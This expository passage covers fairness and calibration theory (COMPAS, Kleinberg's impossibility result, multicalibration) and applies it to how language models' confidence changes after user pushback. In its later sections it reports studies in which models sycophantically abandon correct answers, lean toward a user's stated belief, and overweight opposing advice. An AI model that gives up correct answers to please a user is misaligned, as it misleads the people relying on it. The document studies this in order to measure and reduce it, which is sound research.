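For all defendants together, COMPAS had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%. If both groups had these values, the base rates in the table would give a false positive rate of 43% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would produce this 17-point gap, compared with the 21-point gap in ProPublica's data.

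Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about the scores themselves, without any cutoff. It concerns three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
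- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the two base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let $a$ be a group's base rate, $x$ the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Calibration makes the sum of the scores in each bin equal to the number of people there who have the outcome. Adding up the bins and dividing by the size of the group gives

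$$(1-a)\,x + a\,y = a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a\,(1+x-y) = x$$

The balance conditions require the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups. If $a$ differs between the groups, the second equation can hold for both only when $1+x-y=0$, which makes $x=0$ and $y=1$. Everyone without the outcome then scores 0, and everyone with it scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

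*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the conflict with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are calibrated in both cities. But on the days that turned out sunny, the forecast chance of rain was 80% in A and 20% in B. The mayor of A could complain that her city's sunny days were as sunny as B's and that the forecast drove tourists away. The forecaster can answer that nobody could tell the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance, and that rain was more likely in A.

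This answer is less satisfying when a high score leads to punishment. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. The difference in false positive rates then becomes a difference in punishment. With ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not reoffend would get longer sentences on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. The gap would be 21% of the range between the shortest and longest sentences.

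Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equalizing error rates is the wrong remedy. Suppose society judges detention worthwhile above a 25% risk of violent reoffending. In the Broward data, the best way to equalize false positive rates is to detain one group above 17% risk and the other above 31%, so people with the same risk would be treated differently. Ignoring useful information about black defendants also equalizes the rates, but only once the AUROC of their scores falls from 0.76 to 0.57, which makes decisions about them barely better than random. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues on ethical grounds that equal false positive rates don't measure any aspect of fairness, while Kleinberg and colleagues take no side.

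### Accuracy as the base rate of a context

For a language model, the scores are assigned to answers instead of people, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. The base rate in each context is therefore the model's accuracy, which in the invented example was 95% in neutral conversations and 65% after pushback. The model could be calibrated in both contexts by giving confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 respectively. Under the theorem, however, it could not also keep both its average confidence in correct answers and its average confidence in wrong answers the same across the two contexts.

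At least one of the two averages has to be lower after pushback. The table shows three combinations that satisfy the equation for a calibrated score, starting from an average of 0.50 on wrong answers in neutral conversations.

| Average confidence | Neutral | After pushback, wrong answers unchanged | After pushback, correct answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
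| Wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

To stay calibrated after pushback while keeping its confidence in correct answers at 0.97, the model would have to give low confidence to nearly all its mistakes, which it does poorly even when nobody objects. Unless it improves at this, its confidence in correct answers must be lower after pushback.

Lower confidence in correct answers after an objection is not a fault in itself. A user who disputes a right answer and sees the confidence fall may think the model gave in, but the user is judging by an outcome that was uncertain when the model gave its confidence. To find out whether the drop is too large, a tester has to compare confidence with accuracy across all answers after pushback.

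Chouldechova's equation has a similar consequence for a user who relies only on answers above some confidence cutoff. Suppose 97% of the answers above the cutoff are correct in both contexts, and 80% of all correct answers reach it. Then 47% of wrong answers reach it in neutral conversations, compared with 5% after pushback. Because wrong answers are rare in neutral conversations, that 47% amounts to only about 24 of every 1,000 answers, compared with about 16 of every 1,000 after pushback.

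The conflict between calibration and balance is less troubling here than in criminal justice, for two reasons. First, balance protects the people being scored, but here the scores are given to answers, which are not owed equal treatment. The user needs a number that matches the risk of error, which calibration provides. Second, accuracy in a context depends partly on the model. If accuracy falls because the model abandons correct answers when a user objects, training it to keep them would bring the two base rates closer together.

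### Calibrated scores and unfair treatment

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that calibration within groups is a weak guarantee. They describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants. Within each postal area, black and white applicants default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in areas with more defaults. If the bank bases its risk scores only on the area and ignores income and credit history, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank can then use these scores to turn down nearly all black applicants, including those who would easily qualify on their own records. The scheme resembles redlining, an illegal practice in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods.

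The same loss of information can happen in conversations. If accuracy after pushback is 90% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, as in the earlier example, a confidence of 0.65 on all of them is calibrated for that context. A user who relies only on answers with confidence above 0.80 will then discard every answer given after pushback, including those to easy questions, which are accurate enough to rely on.

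Part of the objection depends on a weaker definition of calibration. Chouldechova requires only that people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in each group, as do Corbett-Davies and Goel. The score need not be a probability, and COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, are not. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a score equal to one minus the true risk meets this definition, although it ranks people in reverse order of risk. That score fails if confidence must also equal the share of correct answers, but the bank's scores can still pass.

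Hébert-Johnson and colleagues offer a better reply by requiring calibration in many more groups. The bank's scores are calibrated for black applicants as a whole but not for black applicants with high incomes and clean credit records. COMPAS scores are similarly miscalibrated by sex. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A check by race alone would miss this difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men because of this difference.

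Calibrating a score within more groups does not solve every problem. If the bank never collected income data, nobody could define the group of high-income applicants. The recorded outcomes may also be biased. Police arrest black and white people at different rates for some of the same offences, so a score can predict arrests accurately and still overstate how often black defendants reoffend. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method does not correct unfair data.

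### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is approximate calibration within every group of a chosen collection $\mathcal{C}$, where the groups may overlap. As before, $S$ is the confidence and $Q$ the true chance that the answer is correct. For a tolerance $\alpha$, the definition from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues requires

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,S-Q \mid S=v,\ X \in G\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every confidence } v$$

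where $X$ is the input. The definition allows exceptions for a share $\alpha$ of each group, since some confidence levels contain very few cases. The expectation runs over the group's own members, so a 15-point error in a rare group still counts as 15 points, unlike in Futami and Ishida's version.

The collection could contain every group that a combination of four attributes can describe, such as medical questions in Swahili with pushback after the first turn. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call such groups computationally identifiable, because a simple program can decide what belongs to them. Calibrating for every input is impossible, so calibration is required only within these groups, which still cover far more than the few broad groups that allow schemes like the bank's.

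Their algorithm corrects one error at a time:

1. Start with any confidence for each input. The original version starts with 0.5 everywhere.
2. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. A cell contains the members of one group whose confidence falls in one interval. Ignore cells that are too small to measure.
3. For each cell, compute the residual, which is the share of correct answers minus the mean confidence.
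4. If the residual is larger than the tolerance, add it to the confidence of every answer in the cell. Replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no cell has a residual above the tolerance. Then replace the confidences in each interval with their average.

In the half-and-half mix of neutral and pushback conversations, two corrections are enough if every answer starts at 0.80.

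| Correction | Residual | New confidence | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.80 everywhere | 0.16000 |
| Neutral answers at 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14875 |
| Pushback answers at 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0.13750 |

Each correction lowers the Brier score by 0.01125. In general, if a cell has residual $r$, shifting its confidences by $r$ changes its mean squared error as follows, where $Y$ is the outcome:

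$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(S+r-Y)^2] = 2r\,\mathbb{E}[Y-S] - r^2 = r^2$$

The last step works because $r$ is the average of $Y-S$ in the cell. If the cell contains a share $w$ of all answers, the overall score falls by $wr^2$, which is $0.5 \times 0.15^2 = 0.01125$ here. Replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1 can only lower the error further.

The algorithm has to stop because the Brier score cannot fall below zero. With a tolerance of 0.05 and cells that contain at least 10% of the answers, each correction lowers the score by at least $0.1 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00025$. If the score starts at 0.16, the algorithm can make at most 640 corrections.

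Overlapping groups lengthen the process because a correction for one group can make confidence worse in part of another. Suppose half the questions are medical, and users push back on 80% of medical answers and 20% of the others. Accuracy still depends only on pushback, so it is 71% for medical questions. If the algorithm checks the medical group first, it needs five corrections.

| Cell | Share of answers | Shift | Fall in Brier score |
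|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, at 0.80 | 50% | −0.09 | 0.00405 |
| Neutral, at 0.80 | 40% | +0.15 | 0.00900 |
| Neutral, at 0.71 | 10% | +0.24 | 0.00576 |
| Pushback, at 0.80 | 10% | −0.15 | 0.00225 |
| Pushback, at 0.71 | 40% | −0.06 | 0.00144 |

The first correction moves neutral medical answers from 0.80 to 0.71, further from their accuracy of 95%, and the third fixes this. The overall score still falls at every step, by a total of 0.0225, the same as with two corrections.

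### The costs of multicalibration

These calculations assume that the accuracy of each cell is known. In practice the algorithm has to estimate it from graded answers, and reusing the same answers is risky because each correction determines which cells the algorithm checks next. After many rounds, it could be fitting chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the information the algorithm gets from the data. It submits its current mean confidence for a cell and gets a noisy estimate of the accuracy only if the confidence is far off. Otherwise it gets only confirmation that the confidence is close enough. With this safeguard, the number of graded answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although it rises steeply as the tolerance or the minimum group size shrinks.

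Computing time is a bigger obstacle for large collections, because the algorithm checks every group in turn. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that much faster methods exist for some structured collections but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, not for all.

They also prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. For any chosen set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared error within $6\alpha$ of the best one in the set. This bound is loose, since a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.01$ allows the error to be 0.06 higher, more than twice the 0.0225 improvement in the example. They prove separately that corrections make a predictor more accurate if they change its outputs substantially.

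The algorithm requires each input's group memberships, which may be unclear in a conversation. For example, "Are you sure?" could be an objection or a simple request for confirmation. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) studies groups with uncertain membership. One of its measures assigns each case entirely to its most likely group. The other splits each case among the groups in proportion to their probabilities, so a message with a 70% chance of being an objection would contribute 70% of its error to the pushback group and 30% to the neutral group.

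Dai and colleagues keep predictions calibrated simultaneously for all plausible ways of dividing the data into groups. Over $T$ predictions, the total calibration error of their method grows in proportion to $T^{1/2}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for learning the groups first and then calibrating within each. After 10,000 predictions, that is roughly 100 against 460 if we ignore constant factors. Their method also works when the groups are not clearly separate, which is likely for groups based on users' attitudes.

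Rare groups remain a problem in real audits because there may be too little data to test them. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested three leading skin cancer detectors for miscalibration by age, sex and skin tone. Instead of relying on a fixed list of groups, they trained additional models on part of the data to predict where each detector was wrong, then tested those predictions on the rest. The detectors often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new data. But the only dataset with skin tones had 603 images, and so few came from people with darker skin that the researchers restricted the skin tone analysis to the two lightest of six types, leaving calibration for the other four untested.

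### Nationality and popularity

Researchers have since applied multicalibration to language models. Chen and colleagues found that these models' calibration can differ between groups. Mistral-7B had a good pooled calibration curve but was very poorly calibrated for almost all Indian and Chinese people. They also grouped people by popularity, measured by how many Wikipedia pages link to them, and found that confidence tended to be better calibrated for well-known people than for obscure ones.

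The two results may overlap. If the Indian and Chinese people in the sample had fewer links than the Americans, lower popularity could explain part of the difference between nationalities. Separate curves for nationality and popularity can't show whether it does, but a multicalibration check would include combined groups such as well-known Indian people.

The good pooled curve, which was based on the consistency of repeated answers, was also an exception. When Chen and colleagues instead asked Mistral-7B to state its confidence, calibration loss on birth years was about 0.70, which corresponds to a typical gap of more than 80 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The consistency method's loss was less than 0.01. Pooled calibration hid the differences between nationalities only where it looked good.

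### Language

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how calibration varies across more than 100 languages, using eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and their confidence was measured as the probability of the chosen option. The table gives results for a human-translated version of the MMLU exam in 15 languages.

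| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

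A developer who tested only in English would choose LLaMA3 for its calibration, although Qwen3 is much better calibrated in the other languages. Seven of the eight models had a higher ECE outside English. The exception, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated both in English and in the other languages. Outside English, all eight models were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A model's ECE need not be higher in languages where it is less accurate. LLaMA3 answered 61% of the English questions correctly and 41% of the others, so if it were calibrated, it would have been less confident outside English. Zhou and colleagues found that its confidence dropped too far, leaving it underconfident in the other languages taken together. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in both English and the other languages. Lowering confidence in every language would improve Aya's calibration but make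 LLaMA3's worse.

Even "other languages" is too broad a group. LLaMA3's ECE was 0.105 in Portuguese, 0.331 in Arabic and 0.419 in Chinese, where its accuracy was only 23%. Because confidence cannot fall below zero, underconfidence can account for at most 0.23 of the Chinese ECE, and at least 0.19 must come from overconfidence. This runs against the general pattern, but the accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the result may reflect a problem with the test format. LLaMA3's lowest ECE outside English was 0.082, in Yoruba, but its accuracy there was 27% and its AUROC 0.58. The model was close to guessing, and its low confidence mostly reflected that.

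The amount of training data in each language probably explains part of the gap. Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages, and its ECE was only 0.016 higher outside English. Qwen2.5's training data covered 29, and its ECE was 0.055 higher. On a second test with 122 languages, LLaMA3 had better Brier scores in languages with more text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.59. These comparisons do not isolate the cause, since Qwen3 also had twice as much training text overall as Qwen2.5.

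Zhou and colleagues also compared calibration across the models' layers, which process text in sequence. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. They suggest that training centred on English adapts the final layers to English and makes confidence less well calibrated in other languages. The gap between English and other languages also appeared when models wrote free-form answers or reasoned step by step, so it does not depend on the multiple-choice format.

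## Experiments that compare confidence changes with Bayes' rule

A user's objection comes after the model's answer and may be evidence against it, unlike the language of the question, which the user chooses before the model answers. When the objection is evidence, some loss of confidence is reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, tells us how much confidence the model should lose if we know how often users object to right answers and to wrong ones.

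### How far an objection should lower confidence

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.80, and 800 of them are right. Users object to 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. (These rates are invented.)

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User objects | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| User does not object | 720 | 80 | 800 | 90% |

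After an objection, confidence in the first answer should fall to 0.40. If the user doesn't object, it should rise to 0.90, because users dispute most wrong answers. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})} = \frac{0.80}{0.20}\times\frac{0.10}{0.60} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Odds of 2 to 3 correspond to a probability of 0.40. The fraction 0.10/0.60 is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. The further it is below 1, the more an objection should lower confidence.

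The result applies to the model's first answer. If the question has only two options, the other option now has a probability of 0.60 and the model should switch to it. If the question is open-ended, the 0.60 may be spread over many alternatives, and the first answer may still be the best one available.

With these objection rates, the same objection should lower confidence from 0.95 to 0.76, but from 0.50 to 0.14. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in nine models. Outside evidence helped them less, and harmed them more, on questions they were already good at. None of the nine did best with a rule that considered only the source of the evidence.

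The two possible confidences, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original one: $0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.80$. This holds for any reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, so a reasoner who can predict that their confidence will rise should raise it now. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this property into a test for predictable changes in a model's confidence, especially changes in favour of its prior belief.

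### Calibration and constancy

Many tests of pushback use a script that objects to every answer, right or wrong. The objection therefore carries no information about whether the answer is right, even though its wording may be identical to a real user's. The likelihood ratio is 1, so confidence in the first answer should stay at 0.80.

Constancy, which means keeping the same confidence after an objection, is therefore a different standard from calibration. The two match only when objections carry no information. The table compares a model that always keeps its confidence at 0.80 with one that follows Bayes' rule for the invented users.

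| | Script that objects to every answer | Users who object mostly to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.80 | Calibrated, Brier score 0.16 | 40 points overconfident after an objection, 10 points underconfident otherwise, Brier score 0.16 |
| 0.40 after an objection, 0.90 otherwise | 40 points underconfident, Brier score 0.32 | Calibrated, Brier score 0.12 |

A developer who used the scripted test to choose between these models would pick the one that is worse in use. Pooled ECE on real conversations would not reveal the mistake, since the constant model scores zero there too.

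A model can't always tell a test from a real conversation. If half of all conversations came from the script and half from the invented users, 2,000 answers would draw 1,200 objections, and 880 of the disputed answers would be right. For a model that couldn't tell the two apart, the calibrated confidence after an objection would be 0.73, which is wrong for both the script and the users.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) measured how often users pushed back in their next message after the assistant challenged or endorsed a position they had stated. It used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and also had a GPT model play the user in the same conversations. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to these rates, starting from a confidence of 0.80, to show how informative the pushback is.

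| Who responds, and to what | Pushback when the assistant is right | Pushback when the assistant is wrong | Calibrated confidence after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% | 0.76 |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% | 0.70 |
| Simulated users, after a challenge | 21.1% | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Simulated users, after an endorsement | 16.2% | 58.1% | 0.53 |

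Real users' objections were much weaker evidence than those in the invented example. For challenges, the intervals around the two rates overlap, so these challenges might carry almost no information. These figures are tentative, because a language model judged who was right and Huang had not planned this comparison in advance. When a different model judged 150 of the challenges, the rates were 14% and 27%, which would make the calibrated confidence 0.67.

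So for objections like these, keeping confidence constant may be closer to correct than the 0.40 in the worked case suggests. But replacing a script with a simulated user can create the opposite problem. This simulator objected mostly when the assistant was wrong, so its objections are stronger evidence of an error than those of real users.

A tester can adapt a scripted test by weighting its results. If each right answer counts as 0.10 and each wrong one as 0.60, the 800 right and 200 wrong answers become 80 and 120, and the calibrated confidence becomes 80/200, or 0.40. The weights should come from the model's intended users.

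The content of an objection also matters. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two kinds of message. One suggested a wrong answer without reasons, and the other supplied a reference note with evidence for the right answer. They counted how often the unsupported suggestion made a model abandon a right answer, and how often the note made it correct a wrong one. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

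Training models to resist unsupported pushback often made them less willing to accept good evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, this training reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model accepted good evidence by about 50 points. Training models to resist unsupported pushback and accept good evidence still failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

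Newer commercial models differ from each other in a similar way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the models had got wrong. A test that used only false suggestions from users would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, but it would not show how rarely Opus 5 accepted correct suggestions.

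### Advice with a stated accuracy

In these experiments, the model has to guess how informative an objection is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) removed this guesswork in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* by stating the accuracy of the advice. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

1. The model chooses between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3. The researchers read its confidence in each option from the token probabilities, rescaled to improve calibration.
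2. A second prompt repeats the question. It either shows the model's first answer or replaces it with "xx".
3. The prompt also describes advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser gives the same answer, gives the opposite answer, or has its answer replaced by "xx". The last of these is neutral advice.
4. The model makes a final choice. The researchers again read its confidence in the option it chose first, even if it has since switched.

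Accuracy had six levels, so each of 2,000 questions appeared in 36 versions. Hiding the first answer is possible because the model, unlike a person, has no memory of its choice apart from the text in the prompt.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, which starts from the model's first confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule, using the adviser's stated accuracy. An adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees with 30% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the first confidence is 0.80, opposing advice should lower it to 0.63 and agreeing advice should raise it to 0.90. Neutral advice should leave it unchanged.

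The table shows the average signed difference from the ideal observer, where positive values mean overconfidence in the first answer. The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its results use this sign. The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger Gemma model and on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 500 questions per version.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
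|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | +0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Neutral | Shown | +0.210 | +0.144 | +0.136 |
| Agreeing | Hidden | +0.051 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agreeing | Shown | +0.090 | +0.069 | +0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Shown | +0.086 | +0.007 | −0.250 |
| Average of the six | | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

For Gemma 3 12B, the six scores average only about +0.02, because underconfidence after opposing advice cancels overconfidence in the other conditions. Their average absolute value is 0.12. This is the same kind of cancellation as in pooled calibration, except that the comparison here is with the ideal observer instead of the share of correct answers.

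### Too much weight on opposing advice

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would. For agreeing advice, the ratio was only 1.10. For opposing advice, the ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. At the average ratio of 2.58, opposing advice from a 70% accurate adviser would lower a confidence of 0.80 to about 0.37, while Bayes' rule would lower it to 0.63. These ratios can become very large when the Bayesian change in the denominator is small, so they need some caution. The signed scores don't have this weakness, and they also show a large error.

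The overreaction is easier to see in the confidence levels at which the model switched answers. With two options, the ideal observer should switch after opposing advice only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the initial confidence at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time after such advice.

| Stated accuracy of adviser | Ideal switching point | Observed switching point |
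|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model usually followed opposing advice when its own confidence was below 0.77, even if the adviser's accuracy on two-option questions was 50%, no better than a coin toss. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found a similar problem with four-option questions. Two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25%, which is chance level, or 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. The models in both experiments generally gave more weight to more accurate sources, as did the four commercial models tested by Shapira and colleagues, but this doesn't mean they gave each source the right amount of weight.

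Part of the underconfidence may come from the second prompt itself. When the advice is neutral and the first answer is hidden, the model receives no new information, so the score should be zero. It was 0.001 for Gemma 3 12B, which supports the method, but −0.154 for GPT-4o. Subtracting this baseline from GPT-4o's score of −0.312 after opposing advice leaves about −0.16, or about half.

### Too much confidence in a visible answer

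Gemma 3 12B's confidence rose by 0.21 when it was shown its own first answer. The answer added no evidence, since the model's first confidence already took it into account. After opposing advice, the model changed its answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time when it was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying the visible answer. They used an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is even, and sometimes displayed a wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so its response still depended on the question. In another version, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. The model then changed about a third of its answers whether the first answer was visible or not. The effect seems to depend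 on the answer being the model's own.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* supports this interpretation. Six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

In ordinary conversations the model's first answer is always visible, so two errors can offset each other within a single context. Seeing its own answer made Gemma 3 27B more confident, while opposing advice lowered its confidence too much, and together these errors produced an almost perfect score of +0.007. For the 12B model, opposing advice still had twice the effect that Bayes' rule prescribes after the researchers subtracted the boost from the visible answer. Correcting only one of these errors could make overall calibration worse.

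Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this pattern, since they would expect a sycophantic model to give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. The advice in their experiment also came from another model, not the user. An experiment has to vary the source of the opinion to separate the effect of the user from the effect of an opinion in general.

### Separating the user from the opinion

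*BASIL*, a set of measures for sycophancy, compares models' answers to three versions of the same question. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave models some evidence and asked for the probability of an outcome. The prompt contains no opinion in the abstract condition, attributes a belief that the outcome will occur to a named person in the third-party condition, and attributes the same belief to "I" in the user condition.

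The questions had no certain answer. Models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was socially acceptable in a particular country. They stated their probabilities as percentages in their written responses.

In all six models without special training, the stated probability was significantly higher when the user held the belief than when a third party did. The difference in natural log odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. A shift of 0.07 would move a probability from 0.80 to 0.81, while a shift of 1.16 would move it from 0.80 to 0.93. For GPT-4o mini, the user's belief produced a total shift of 0.40, only 0.08 more than a third party's belief did.

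A model that responds more to a user than to a stranger may be treating the user as better informed rather than flattering them. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed unsupported claims more often when they came from users than from neutral third parties. But a user's false claim had about the same effect whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This suggests that the models gave the user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than seeking the user's approval.

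### How BASIL measures Bayesian error

To judge whether a shift is an error, Atwell and colleagues use the model's own probabilities. They ask for the probability of outcome $X$ before the evidence, and for the probability of evidence $E$ with and without $X$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should state after the evidence:

$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \text{not }X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

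Bayesian error is the root mean squared difference between this value and the probability the model states. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so it also works for moral questions.

For example, a model might give $X$ a probability of 0.60, and give the evidence a probability of 0.60 if $X$ is true and 0.30 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $X$ given the evidence is then 0.75. If the model instead states 0.65, and a user's opinion raises its answer to 0.72, the error falls from 0.10 to 0.03. If the model states 0.85 and the opinion raises its answer to 0.92, the error grows from 0.10 to 0.17.

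Sycophancy can therefore reduce error in a model that updates too little. The table shows how the error changed between the abstract and user conditions. The last two columns include only cases where the user's opinion raised the stated probability.

| Model | All cases | Stated probability already too high | Stated probability too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.059 | +0.072 | −0.200 |
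| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.037 | +0.213 | −0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.032 | +0.081 | −0.355 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.016 | +0.068 | −0.168 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.012 | +0.097 | −0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.004 | +0.032 | −0.091 |

The overall changes are small because the two kinds of case offset each other. Atwell and colleagues describe the reductions as right for the wrong reason, since the opinion happens to compensate for a failure to use the evidence. The error increases in the third column because raising a probability that is already too high must increase the error. The reductions are more informative, because a large shift could have overshot the target.

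BASIL leaves the user's opinion out of the calculated probability, so it treats that opinion as carrying no information, like an objection from a script that objects to every answer. If users are often right, some of what BASIL counts as error is reasonable updating.

### Corrections based on Bayesian error

Atwell and colleagues tested one correction that doesn't require retraining the model. It first calibrates the probabilities that the model gives before it receives the evidence, by fitting a rising curve to the outcomes. Calibration multiplies these earlier odds by some factor, and the correction then multiplies the model's odds after the evidence by the same factor.

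Suppose a model raises its probability from 0.80 to 0.90, as Bayes' rule requires given its other probabilities, but a calibrated starting point would have been 0.60. Correcting only the first number means Bayes' rule now requires the second to be 0.77, but it stays at 0.90, an error of 0.13. Rescaling the second number to 0.77 removes the error. In the experiments, calibrating only the first probability also increased Bayesian error, while correcting both reduced it.

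This reduction doesn't mean that the models responded better to evidence. The correction multiplies the odds of the stated and calculated probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between the two odds stays the same. However, a given odds ratio corresponds to a smaller difference in probability near 0 or 1. Sycophancy therefore hardly changed when measured in log odds. For GPT-4o mini, the total shift was 0.398 before the correction and 0.402 after.

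The other two corrections retrained Llama 3.2 1B. BayesSFT trained the model on 600 of its own most consistent probabilities. BayesDPO trained it to prefer, from pairs of candidate probabilities, the one closer to the Bayesian value. Both significantly reduced Bayesian error, but they affected sycophancy differently.

| Shift in log odds | Before | BayesSFT | BayesDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no opinion to a third party's opinion | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
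| From a third party's opinion to the user's | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Total | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT nearly eliminated the user-specific effect but made the model much more responsive to third parties. With five sampled responses per question instead of one, the model's total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77 under BayesSFT but still fell to 0.34 under BayesDPO. Both methods also train the model towards the same probability with and without an opinion, which is appropriate only if the opinion is uninformative.

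### Limits of the Bayesian comparison

Kumaran and colleagues made up both the adviser in their experiments and its stated accuracy. In the opposing condition, the advice contradicted every answer the model gave. Gemma 3 12B was right about 76% of the time, so the opposing advice was right only about 24% of the time, whatever accuracy the prompt gave. If the prompt gives an accuracy of 80%, the ideal observer lowers a confidence of 0.80 to 0.50. But if the model's initial confidence was calibrated, about 80% of those first answers would be right, so the ideal observer would be underconfident by 30 percentage points when its confidence is compared with the graded answers.

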